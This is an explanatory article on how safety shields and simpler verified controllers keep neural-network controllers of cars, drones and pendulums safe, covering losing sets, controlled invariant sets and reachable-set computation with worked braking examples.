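# When a safety shield must override a neural controller, and how a simpler verified controller sets the limits

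## Neural controllers, shields and reachable sets

A neural controller is a trained neural network that controls a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a pendulum, by turning measurements of the system into commands. These networks can perform very well, but engineers can rarely prove that a given network will never cause a crash. They can instead add a shield, a second, much simpler component that sits between the network and the machine, checks each command and replaces any that would endanger safety. Shields are studied in control engineering, where the arrangement is called runtime assurance, and in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines.

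### The control loop

Suppose a car is closing on a slower car in the same lane. The state consists of the distance *d* between the cars and the closing speed *v*, the rate at which that distance shrinks. These two numbers describe the situation well enough for most purposes. The neural controller reads the state and outputs an action, which here is how hard to brake. The car holds that action for a fixed interval, called the control step, and then the controller reads the new state and outputs another action.

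The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, write it as

x′ = f(x, u, w)

where x is the current state, u the action and w the disturbance, meaning whatever affects the next state without being the controller's choice. For the car, the disturbance could be the driver in front touching the brakes. If the lead car keeps its speed, and the car behind brakes at *a* metres per second squared for a control step of Δ seconds, the rule becomes

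d′ = d − vΔ + ½aΔ²
v′ = v − aΔ

If the lead car also brakes, at a rate *w*, then a − w replaces a in both lines. The unsafe set, the states that count as failure, is every state with d at or below zero.

Equations like these are only models. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) warns that a safety guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real machine's behavior differs significantly from the model's. One remedy is to include the difference in the model as part of the disturbance.

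### Why a trained policy carries no guarantee

Engineers often train neural controllers by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network to increase the total reward. A rule that maps states to actions is called a "policy", so a neural controller is also called a neural policy. Designers can subtract reward for every collision, which makes collisions rarer but doesn't rule them out, because training improves the average reward, and that average can be high even if a few runs end in a collision.

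*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example with a bouncing ball. The state is the ball's height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the controller either hits the ball or leaves it alone, and a hit has an effect only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each hit adds a penalty of 1, and letting the ball go dead adds 1,000. The learned policy came close to the lowest possible average penalty, with about 48 hits in two minutes, but it was not safe.

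This may happen because a one-in-2,000 chance of a dead ball adds only 0.5 to the average penalty, so using one extra hit to remove it would make the score worse. Raising the penalty for a dead ball lowers the probability below which the extra hit isn't worthwhile, but never to zero. Hobbs and colleagues also note that safety terms in a reward are hard to weight and can harm performance in unexpected ways. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner has to try actions during training to find out what they do, and some of those actions will be unsafe.

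A finished network can sometimes be proved safe, which makes a shield unnecessary. But according to Corsi and colleagues, most methods for doing so either fail to scale to large networks or cannot handle safety over unlimited time, and all of them need access to the network's parameters, which an outside supplier may not provide.

### What a shield takes in and puts out

In its simplest form, a shield takes the current state and the neural controller's proposed action, and outputs the action that the machine carries out. The shield intervenes when its output differs from the proposal. Corsi and colleagues call a shield minimally intervening if it intervenes only when the proposed action could, under some disturbance, lead to a state for which the shield has no safe action.

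This definition doesn't depend on what is inside the network. The shield would work the same way with a human in control, and engineers can retrain the network without verifying the shield again. The guarantee does depend on how much disturbance the designers allow for. Some shields assume the worst possible behavior from their surroundings, which gives an absolute guarantee within the model. Such a guarantee isn't always achievable. A drone can't rule out every collision if other aircraft may fly erratically, so Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that keep the probability of failure below a chosen threshold.

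A shield can act before or after the network chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the network a list of safe actions to choose from. This leaves the decision with the learning algorithm, and it is easy to set up if a version of the algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, but it can be awkward otherwise. A post-shield lets the network choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It can be added to almost any system, but careless use during training can slow the learner's exploration and obscure which action earned a reward, since the reward may belong to an action the learner never chose. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the remedy is to credit the reward to the shield's replacement action.

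Their demonstration used a pre-shield. A simulated drone had to deliver packages on a grid while a second drone, modelled as an attacker, tried to hit it. The shielded learner never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded one, which eventually reached a similar reward after many crashes.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. Brorholt and colleagues and Corsi and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for a shield that is already active during training and "post-shielding" for one that engineers add only at deployment. In either vocabulary, overwriting is the natural arrangement for a trained network that now drives a car.

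A shield that rejects an action must supply another. Some designs compute the safe action closest to the proposed one. Others hand control to a trusted backup controller, which is usually far simpler than the network (it is also called a recovery, safety or reversionary controller). For the car, the backup could be a one-line rule to brake at a fixed rate until the closing speed is zero.

The backup on F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, is almost as simple. Its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a student pilot, who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming collision, took over and recovered the aircraft less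 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### From Simplex to shields

The arrangement is older than the current interest in neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture, which they developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They wanted to make upgrades safer, because factories and armed forces were keeping outdated control software that they could not replace without risking a plant shutdown or worse. Simplex lets operators install a new controller while the system runs, with a trusted safety controller in reserve. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Audience members rewrote the control software on the spot and inserted any bugs they liked, but their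 changes could improve the control and not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

Lui Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". His later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), illustrates it with the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and new to that aircraft. The secondary one is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller flies, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller could keep stable, so the simpler controller limits the complex one even when there is no emergency.

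The word "shield" has a separate origin, in hardware verification. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to enforce a few critical properties on circuits too complex to verify as a whole. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Its timing logic may be complex, but the two roads must never have green at once, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield monitors the outputs and corrects one only if it would break a rule, changing as little as possible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, placing the shield either before or after the learner.

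The two traditions now overlap a good deal, and Simplex has also been applied to neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a safety monitor that switches from deep networks to a simpler, safer controller. The paper reports tests on a Furuta pendulum (an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm) and a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner.

### Reachable sets

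A shield has to judge an action by where it leads. The basic tool for this is the reachable set: all the states that a system can be in at a given step, from given starting states and under a given controller. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) defines it one step at a time. Begin with the set X₀ of possible starting states. Apply the controller and the dynamics to every state in it, and the results form the reachable set after one step. Do the same to that set to get the next. If π is the controller, and leaving disturbance aside,

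R₀ = X₀
Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x)) : x in Rₜ }

The car example shows how this works. The distance starts somewhere between 28 and 30 metres, and the closing speed between 9 and 10 metres per second. The controller is the one-line backup rule, braking at 2 metres per second squared, and the control step is a full second to keep the arithmetic easy. On a plot with distance on the horizontal axis and closing speed on the vertical axis, the starting states fill a small rectangle, and the unsafe set is everything on or to the left of the line where distance is zero. After one second the distance is between 19 and 22 metres and the closing speed between 7 and 8 metres per second. The distance is 12 to 16 metres after two seconds, 7 to 12 after three, and 4 to 10 after four. With each step the rectangle moves left and down and grows wider. By the end of the fifth second the closing speed is zero, and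 even in the worst case 3 metres are left.

Those rectangles are slightly too big. Cars that start faster lose more distance in the first second, so the true set after one step is a slanted shape inside the rectangle. One corner of the rectangle represents a car at 19 metres with a closing speed of 7, a state that no car from the starting set ever reaches. A computed set that contains the true set and may be larger is called an over-approximation. Engineers accept the extra states because computing exact reachable sets typically takes a lot of computation. *POLAR-Express* (2023), a paper on systems with neural controllers, describes the usual procedure, which is to compute a set that is certain to contain every possible state at the end of one step and use it as the starting set for the next.

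The over-approximated set contains every state the system can reach. If it doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the controller is safe for those steps. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may include states the system can reach or only states it can't.

A check's horizon is the number of future control steps it covers. Five steps were enough for the car because, once the closing speed is zero, the distance stays the same while the lead car holds its speed. Many systems have no such natural endpoint. For these, Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs. A check over a fixed horizon does not cover what happens after its last step, unless the system has by then reached states known to be permanently safe.

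Suppose the car starts 4 metres nearer, at 24 metres with a closing speed of 10 metres per second. Under the gentle rule it needs 25 metres to lose that speed, so it will hit the car in front. Yet nothing has gone wrong at the start, and harder braking would still prevent the crash. At 8 metres per second squared, the car would need a little over 6 metres. Alshiekh and colleagues make a similar point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal could show up. A shield that waits for visible trouble may act only after the system has entered the losing set, the states from which no available sequence of actions is guaranteed to avoid failure. A shield that relies on the gentle rule will step in while better options remain. Engineers can also distil the neural policy into a simple controller that imitates it, and use the states that this controller provably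 handles as the limit. The remaining questions are how early the shield has to act and which boundary in the space of states should mark that moment.

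## When failure becomes unavoidable

How early a shield has to act depends on momentum as much as on position. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is harmless if parked but deadly at high speed. The fast car has not yet reached the unsafe set, but it is already in the losing set. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as actions that break no rule themselves but lead into such states.

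### The losing set and its complement

The losing set includes the unsafe set. A car in any other losing state may still avoid a crash, for example if the driver in front speeds up at the right moment, but no choice of actions guarantees this. In a model without disturbances, a crash from a losing state is certain, and roboticists call such states "inevitable collision states". *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines these as the states from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually passes through a forbidden state.

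The size of the losing set depends on which disturbances the designers allow. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car with traffic on all sides, which is already in the losing set if other drivers may do anything at all. The paper therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident and that it be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

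From every state outside the losing set, at least one action is certain to keep the system outside it for another step, because a state without such an action would itself be losing. A set C with this property is a controlled invariant set:

for every x in C there is an action u such that f(x, u, w) is in C for every disturbance w

Many sets of safe states are controlled invariant. If the lead car holds its speed, the states with a positive distance and zero closing speed form one such set, since the car behind only has to hold its speed too. The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, so there is a largest one within the safe states, and it is the complement of the losing set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that this largest set is called the "viability kernel" in viability theory and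 the "winning region" in the theory of safety games. In such a game, the controller picks an action before its opponent, the environment, picks a disturbance, so the action must work against every possible disturbance.

The definition Kresse and colleagues use also requires the system to avoid the unsafe set between control steps. Without that condition, a fast drone could be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next, and every recorded state would count as safe.

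### Working backwards from the crash

The standard way to compute the losing set starts at the unsafe set U and works backwards:

L₀ = U
Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ together with every x such that, for every action u, some disturbance w puts f(x, u, w) in Lₖ

The first round adds the states from which every action may lead to failure in one step. Each later round adds the states from which every action may lead to a state already in the set. After k rounds, the set contains every state from which the environment can force a failure within k steps. The computation ends when a round adds no states. This must happen eventually if there are finitely many states, because every earlier round adds at least one.

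Cano and colleagues do the same computation by removing actions. Their algorithm first removes each action that could break a rule at the next step. If a state has no actions left, the algorithm removes every action that could lead to that state. This may leave other states without actions, so the process repeats until no more states run out.

The car example shows how far back the losing set can reach. Suppose the closing speed is 20 metres per second, the car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, the lead car holds its speed and a control step lasts 0.1 seconds. There is no disturbance, and braking as hard as possible is always the best way to avoid a crash. In one step of full braking the car covers

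20 × 0.1 − ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 1.975 metres

At this speed, then, the first round adds every distance up to 1.975 metres. The closing speed is now 19.5 metres per second, and another step of braking covers 1.925 metres, so the second round extends the losing set to 3.9 metres. After ten rounds it reaches 17.5 metres, after twenty 30 metres, after thirty 37.5 metres and after forty 40 metres. It grows no further, because four seconds of braking have removed all the closing speed. The usual formula for braking distance gives the same limit directly:

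v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

where b is the braking rate. At exactly 40 metres the cars just touch, which counts as failure here, so the car has to start braking slightly before that.

A shield that checks only whether the next state is a collision can intervene too late. If a car holds its closing speed at 20 metres per second, it covers 2 metres per control step. The shield does not intervene until the car is 2 metres away, when another step at that speed would close the gap. To avoid a crash, full braking would have had to begin by 40 metres, 19 control steps earlier. Full braking at 2 metres leaves a gap of 2.5 centimetres after one step, which still passes the check, but the car crashes during the next step at about 19.5 metres per second instead of 20.

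A shield that looks one step ahead is enough to keep some machines safe. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) shield a simulated robot that turns by a chosen angle and then moves a chosen distance within one step. The robot has no momentum and can always choose a distance of zero, so every collision-free state has a safe action, and the losing set is no larger than the unsafe set.

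### The latest safe intervention

The 40-metre limit says when braking has to begin, but a shield also has to consider what happens during the next control step. At 41 metres the car is outside the losing set. If the neural controller proposes to hold its speed and the shield agrees, the car will be at 39 metres a step later and can no longer stop in time. The shield has to refuse at 41 metres, while the car is still safe. In general, it should override an action u in state x exactly when

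f(x, u, w) is in the losing set for some disturbance w

The point of refusal therefore depends on the proposal. If the neural controller wants to speed up by 2 metres per second squared for one more step, the car will cover

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres

and its closing speed will rise to 20.2 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2² / 10 = 40.804 metres. The shield must refuse this action at any distance up to 2.01 + 40.804 = 42.814 metres, or about 42.8. The same sum for other proposals gives:

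| Proposed action | Distance covered in the step (m) | Closing speed afterwards (m/s) | Braking distance afterwards (m) | Refuse at or below (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.975 | 19.5 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 1.988 | 19.75 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| Hold speed | 2.000 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Speed up at 2 m/s² | 2.010 | 20.2 | 40.8 | 42.8 |

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use this test for cruise control in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Full braking is always allowed. The controller may choose another action only if the distance left at the end of the control step will still exceed the braking distance. They prove that a car that starts with enough room to brake and obeys this test never collides, however long it drives.

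Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye base their safe following distance on a similar worst case, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole response time and only then brakes. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to their model, no real car could carry out a strategy that left out the response time.

Their model also lets the car in front brake, which can greatly increase the gap needed. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and the lead car at 10, so the closing speed is still 20, and both can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 30² / 10 = 90 metres to stop and the lead car needs 10. The gap must therefore be more than 80 metres, twice the earlier figure, before adding any response time. Distance and closing speed no longer fully describe the state, because the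 required gap now also depends on the lead car's speed.

Some shields use only the state, not the proposed action, to decide when to take over. They must be designed for the worst possible proposal, which in the example means taking over at 42.8 metres even if the neural controller was about to brake. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, tested how much taking over one step earlier matters. A simulated robot moving at 0.3 metres per second had to steer across an enclosure with four round obstacles, under a main controller designed to ignore them. The first version of the shield took over when the robot reached the edge of the losing set. The second took over one step earlier, as soon as some combination of action and disturbance could bring the robot into the losing set before the next decision. Borquez ran each version 100 times at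 each of four control steps, from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Depending on the control step, the robot avoided collisions in only 5 to 11 of the 100 runs with the first version and in 67 to 86 with the second.

The second version still failed fairly often, although the paper includes a proof that it is safe. The proof assumes that the backup controller can always keep the robot out of the losing set after taking over. Borquez had computed that set for a controller that can change its action at any instant, but the simulated controller could change its action only once per control step. Borquez suggests computing the set in discrete steps from the start, as the recursion above does.

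### Minimal intervention

The override rule keeps the system safe, and Corsi and colleagues prove that no safe shield can intervene less. The most permissive safe controller allows, in each state, every action certain to keep the system out of the losing set, and any other safe controller allows only some of these actions. Allowing any other action risks entering the losing set, so a shield must override it, but the shield never needs to override an action this controller allows. The proof doesn't determine which action to substitute, because any allowed action would be safe. Corsi and colleagues choose the one closest to the neural controller's proposal, but note that this may not be the best choice in the long run and that finding the best one is an open problem.

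*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a "perfect" safety filter by the same rule. It proves that a policy trained behind such a filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best safe policy, if the filter stays in place after training. The result depends on the filter using the largest controlled invariant set.

"Minimal" can be a little misleading for other shields. A shield meets the definition if it intervenes only when the system would otherwise leave the set of states for which the shield has a safe action. If the designers have found only part of the safe region, such a shield may still act much earlier than the physics requires.

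### Keeping a safe action available

The next-state check failed because the last action it approved led to a state with no safe action. The check lacked recursive feasibility, the property that a safe action now leaves a safe action available at every later step. A shield that blocks every action leading into the losing set has this property, because every state outside that set has an action that stays outside it.

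A shield can also keep failure avoidable by always storing a complete escape plan, as described in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026). Suppose the gap ahead of the car is 42.5 metres and the neural controller proposes to hold its speed. The shield checks a plan that starts with this action and continues with 40 steps of full braking. The plan ends with zero closing speed and half a metre to spare, so the shield accepts the proposal and stores the braking steps. At the next step the gap is 40.5 metres and the neural controller proposes to hold speed again, but even full braking afterwards would now be too late. The shield rejects the proposal, carries out the first stored braking step and keeps the other 39.

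The plan must end in a controlled invariant set so that the shield can keep extending it. For the car, zero closing speed is enough. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it would need something like a circle it can keep flying. The shield must also start with a valid plan, and the rest of a stored plan remains valid only if the designers have checked it against every disturbance they allow.

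Kim and colleagues approach the same problem through logic. A safety requirement is satisfiable if the controller can meet it in at least one possible course of events, and realizable if the controller can meet it whatever the environment does. They check for realizability before deployment, and call a shield "proper" if it has a safe action in every state it could face. If the check fails, the designers have to change the requirements or another part of the system.

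The rule "never touch the car in front" is not realizable from every state. At a distance of 39 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, no action can prevent a collision. The rule "never enter the losing set", meaning the states from which a collision is unavoidable, is realizable if the car starts outside that set. The shield then has recursive feasibility, because each action it allows leads to a state where it can allow another.

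Combining safety rules can leave a shield with no safe action, even if a shield for each rule alone never runs out of them. Corsi and colleagues describe a small system with two such rules, where in one state no action satisfies both. A shield for both rules has to treat that state as lost and repeat the backward computation in case other states are lost as a result.

### Why shields work with estimates

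The braking example has a simple formula because one action is always best, but most systems have no such shortcut. A common numerical method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, covers the state space with a grid and works backwards in time, computing at each point how close the system will come to failure under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables and that engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. The grid for Borquez's three-variable robot had about 5.1 million. Neural networks can learn an approximation for larger systems, but someone then has to verify it.

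Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, as when a ball bounces. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that the problem is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

Designers therefore estimate the safe region. An inner estimate leaves out some states that are actually safe, so a shield that uses it intervenes early. Corsi and colleagues get such an estimate by dividing the state space into cells and treating all states in a cell alike. Suppose one cell covers distances from 40 to 45 metres and closing speeds from 20 to 21 metres per second. A car at 40 metres and 21 metres per second would need 44.1 metres to stop, so the shield has to treat the whole cell as unsafe, even though a car at 45 metres and 20 metres per second could stop with 5 metres to spare. Smaller cells exclude fewer safe states but take longer to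 compute.

An outer estimate of the safe set includes some losing states, so a shield that uses it can intervene too late. Stopping the backward recursion early produces such an estimate. After 20 rounds, at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the computed losing set reaches only 30 metres. A shield using this set would let the car hold its speed until it was 32 metres away, and full braking from there would still end in a collision at about 9 metres per second. The same kind of error occurs when a model assumes better brakes than the car has. Kresse and colleagues also start with only part of the losing set in ReachECO, a procedure that traces a failed safety check back to an earlier action. They warn that an action can pass their one-step test and still lead to a violation later.

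A shield that overrides too early gives up some performance, but one that overrides too late can't guarantee safety, so a safety proof needs an inner estimate. Any controlled invariant set of safe states will serve, even one far smaller than the largest. One way to find such a set is to analyze a particular controller instead of the best possible one. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) shows that a fixed policy has its own largest safe set. This set excludes states where nothing has gone wrong yet but from which that policy will eventually cause a collision.

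A car closing at 20 metres per second needs 20² / 4 = 100 metres if it follows the gentle rule of braking at 2 metres per second squared. A shield that uses this rule as its boundary would make the car brake at that distance, although harder braking would still work at just over 40 metres. The shield would therefore act about three seconds, or 30 control steps, earlier than necessary. The advantage is that the designers only have to work out where one known controller takes the system, instead of searching through every possible sequence of actions.

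## Computing the states a simple controller can reach

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu use the reachable sets of a linear controller as the shield's boundary. The controller computes each action as a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant, with separate weights for each control step. Wang and Zhu fit these weights to imitate the neural network. If designers analyzed the network itself, a proof of safety would make the shield unnecessary, and a failed proof would leave them with no region to use as a boundary. A simple controller is preferable mainly because errors in one computed set carry over to the next and can grow from step to step.

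### Moving a set forward

Suppose the state is a single number x, such as how far a vehicle is from the middle of its lane. In each control step the controller adds a correction u, and the wind adds a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction:

x′ = x + u + w

With the linear controller u = −0.5x, this becomes x′ = 0.5x + w. If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the controller halves the interval to [−0.5, 0.5] and the wind adds 0.1 at each end, so after one step x is between −0.6 and 0.6. An interval with half-width h becomes one with half-width 0.5h + 0.1. The first five half-widths are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and they keep shrinking towards 0.2, where the controller removes as much as the wind adds.

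These intervals are exact. For most systems the computed sets are over-approximations, and each must contain everything the system could reach from the previous computed set, including from states in that set that the system can't actually reach. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves by induction that such sets always contain the true reachable sets. The first computed set is the starting set. If a computed set contains the true set at one step, the next computed set contains everything that can follow from it. The paper's method returns "proven" if the computed sets satisfy the specification and "unknown" otherwise.

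### Why a network is harder to analyze

Now suppose a neural network computes the same correction, −0.5x, but the analysis tool can establish only the range of its outputs. For x between −1 and 1, that range is −0.5 to 0.5. The tool has to allow for combinations that never occur, such as x = 1 with u = 0.5, when the network would actually output −0.5. The half-width now grows from h to 1.5h + 0.1:

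| Control step | Exact half-width | Half-width using only the output range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.875 |

After four steps the computed interval is more than 23 times too wide, although the controller is the same in both columns. Early tools had much the same problem. They computed bounds on a network's outputs and passed these to a separate reachability tool, which often led to large over-approximation errors, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Later tools preserve some of the link between state and action by approximating the network's function, for example with a polynomial. A trade-off remains, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues explain in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). Methods that push sets through the network and the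 dynamics can handle more state variables but lose precision, while methods that encode both as one large search problem are more precise but much slower.

The yearly ARCH competition tests tools on networks that control simulated physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results, from four tools on 12 benchmarks. The tools do well on small problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the car in front suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, and none took much more than three seconds to compute the result. The proof from immrax assumed that the network updates its action continuously instead of once per control step.

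A quadrotor with 12 state variables was harder. The tool CORA proved within 33 seconds that the network brings the quadrotor to the right altitude and keeps it there. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

Frequent control steps make the computation harder. In the CartPole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its action every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second proof has to cover 500 steps. Only CORA produced one, after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original volume. No tool solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark for its full starting set. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed sets grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and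 colleagues attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's nonlinear safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance between the two spacecraft.

All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the list of proved, disproved and unsettled cases was essentially the same as in 2025. Direct verification, once considered out of reach, is now practical for some small networks over a few seconds. Verification time also depends on how the network was trained. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a navigation network trained in the ordinary way, but 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Still, a designer who wants a proof over hundreds of steps, or has to repeat the analysis every time the model changes, has good reason to choose a simpler controller.

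### Linear controllers with bounded noise

With several state variables, the numbers in the lane example become vectors and matrices. A linear system follows the rule

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where the matrix A describes what the state does on its own and B describes the effect of the action. If the controller is u = Kx, the two matrices combine into a single one, M = A + BK. With W as the set of possible disturbances, the reachable sets are

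Sₜ₊₁ = MSₜ ⊕ W

Here MSₜ is the result of applying M to every state in Sₜ, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of one member from each set. If the weights change at each step, M becomes Mₜ. A constant term in the controller moves the set without changing its shape. In the lane example, M is 0.5 and W is the interval [−0.1, 0.1].

Written out for a fixed M, the set after t steps is

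Sₜ = MᵗS₀ ⊕ W ⊕ MW ⊕ M²W ⊕ … ⊕ Mᵗ⁻¹W

In the lane example, the first term shrinks to zero, and the disturbances add up to 0.1 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2.

The calculation must let the disturbance change from step to step. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) gives a similar formula but factors out a single w, which covers only a constant disturbance. This matters if the controller overcorrects. With M = −0.5, a constant disturbance of 0.1 contributes −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05 after two steps, but a disturbance of −0.1 followed by 0.1 contributes 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

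Linear controllers can be verified on much larger systems. Xiong and Jagannathan report verifying systems with over 800 dimensions, while the largest ARCH benchmarks have 12. Their systems were also linear, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage.

### Boxes, zonotopes and flowpipes

A tool also has to choose how to store each set, and that choice determines what information it loses. A box stores one interval per state variable. This takes very little memory, and checking whether a state is inside takes only a few comparisons, but a box can't record how the variables depend on one another. In the earlier example of a car braking at 2 metres per second squared, this didn't make the distance estimates less accurate. The car with the shortest distance also had the highest closing speed, so the corner of the box that combined those two values was a state the car could actually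 reach.

A weight bobbing on a spring is harder to handle. In suitable units, its position and velocity trace out a circle. Suppose both start between −1 and 1, so the starting set is a square, and each control step moves the state an eighth of the way round the circle. After one step the square is standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of √2, or about 1.41. If the tool starts each step from the previous box, the half-width is 2 after two steps and 16 after eight, although the true set is by then back where it started. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

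Zonotopes avoid it for linear systems. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₚ, called generators, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₚgₚ

where each α is between −1 and 1. The starting square has two generators, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and to turn the square, the tool simply turns the generators. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, compare the common types of set and list which operations each can represent. A zonotope remains a zonotope under any linear map, and the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes just joins their lists of generators. The recursion for a linear controller needs nothing else, so its zonotopes are exact.

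The shared factors α also record how the action depends on the state, information that the network's output range lacks. In the lane example, the state is x = α and the action is u = −0.5α, so the tool can compute x + u = 0.5α.

However, the lists of generators grow. With two state variables and a box-shaped disturbance, each step adds two generators, which makes 202 after 100 steps. A tool can shorten a long list by using a slightly larger zonotope, but Althoff and colleagues point out that this brings back the wrapping effect. For systems where M never changes, they describe how to avoid this by propagating the starting set and the disturbances separately and keeping a running total of the disturbances. This method doesn't carry over directly to a controller with new weights at every step, because each new matrix changes the effect of all earlier disturbances.

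Zonotopes also work poorly for nonlinear dynamics, which can bend a set into a shape that no zonotope matches. A Taylor model handles curvature by combining a polynomial with an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. Ábrahám's lecture slides *Hybrid Systems* illustrate this with the function eˣ for x between −1 and 1. The polynomial 1 + x needs an error interval of ±0.8, while 1 + x + x²/2 needs only ±0.3.

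For reachable sets, the variables of the polynomial are the starting state and time, as Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan explain in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*. Their tool Flow* builds a flowpipe this way, as a chain of sets that together cover a stretch of time. For each short time step, the tool computes a polynomial that approximates the motion and finds an error interval large enough to guarantee that the result contains the true motion. It guesses an error interval, checks it, and tries a larger one if the check fails. The set at the end of each step becomes the starting set for the next.

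The polynomial tracks how each later state depends on the starting state, but the error interval is just a box and does not. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) warns that the total error can become large as these intervals pass through several models. Wide sets also cause trouble, because a Taylor polynomial matches a function best around a single point. Xie and Alanwar tried a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 on 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. The resulting set was 30 million times as wide as the true one, and raising the degree made it worse. When they instead fit Chebyshev polynomials to the whole interval, the set was only 1.3 times as wide. The sigmoid function, common in neural networks, can cause the same trouble when it switches sharply.

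Wang and Zhu use Flow* because the system's dynamics may be nonlinear even though the controller is linear. Their model gives the state only at the end of each control step, so their reachable sets don't cover the motion between steps.

### Proofs with and without a horizon

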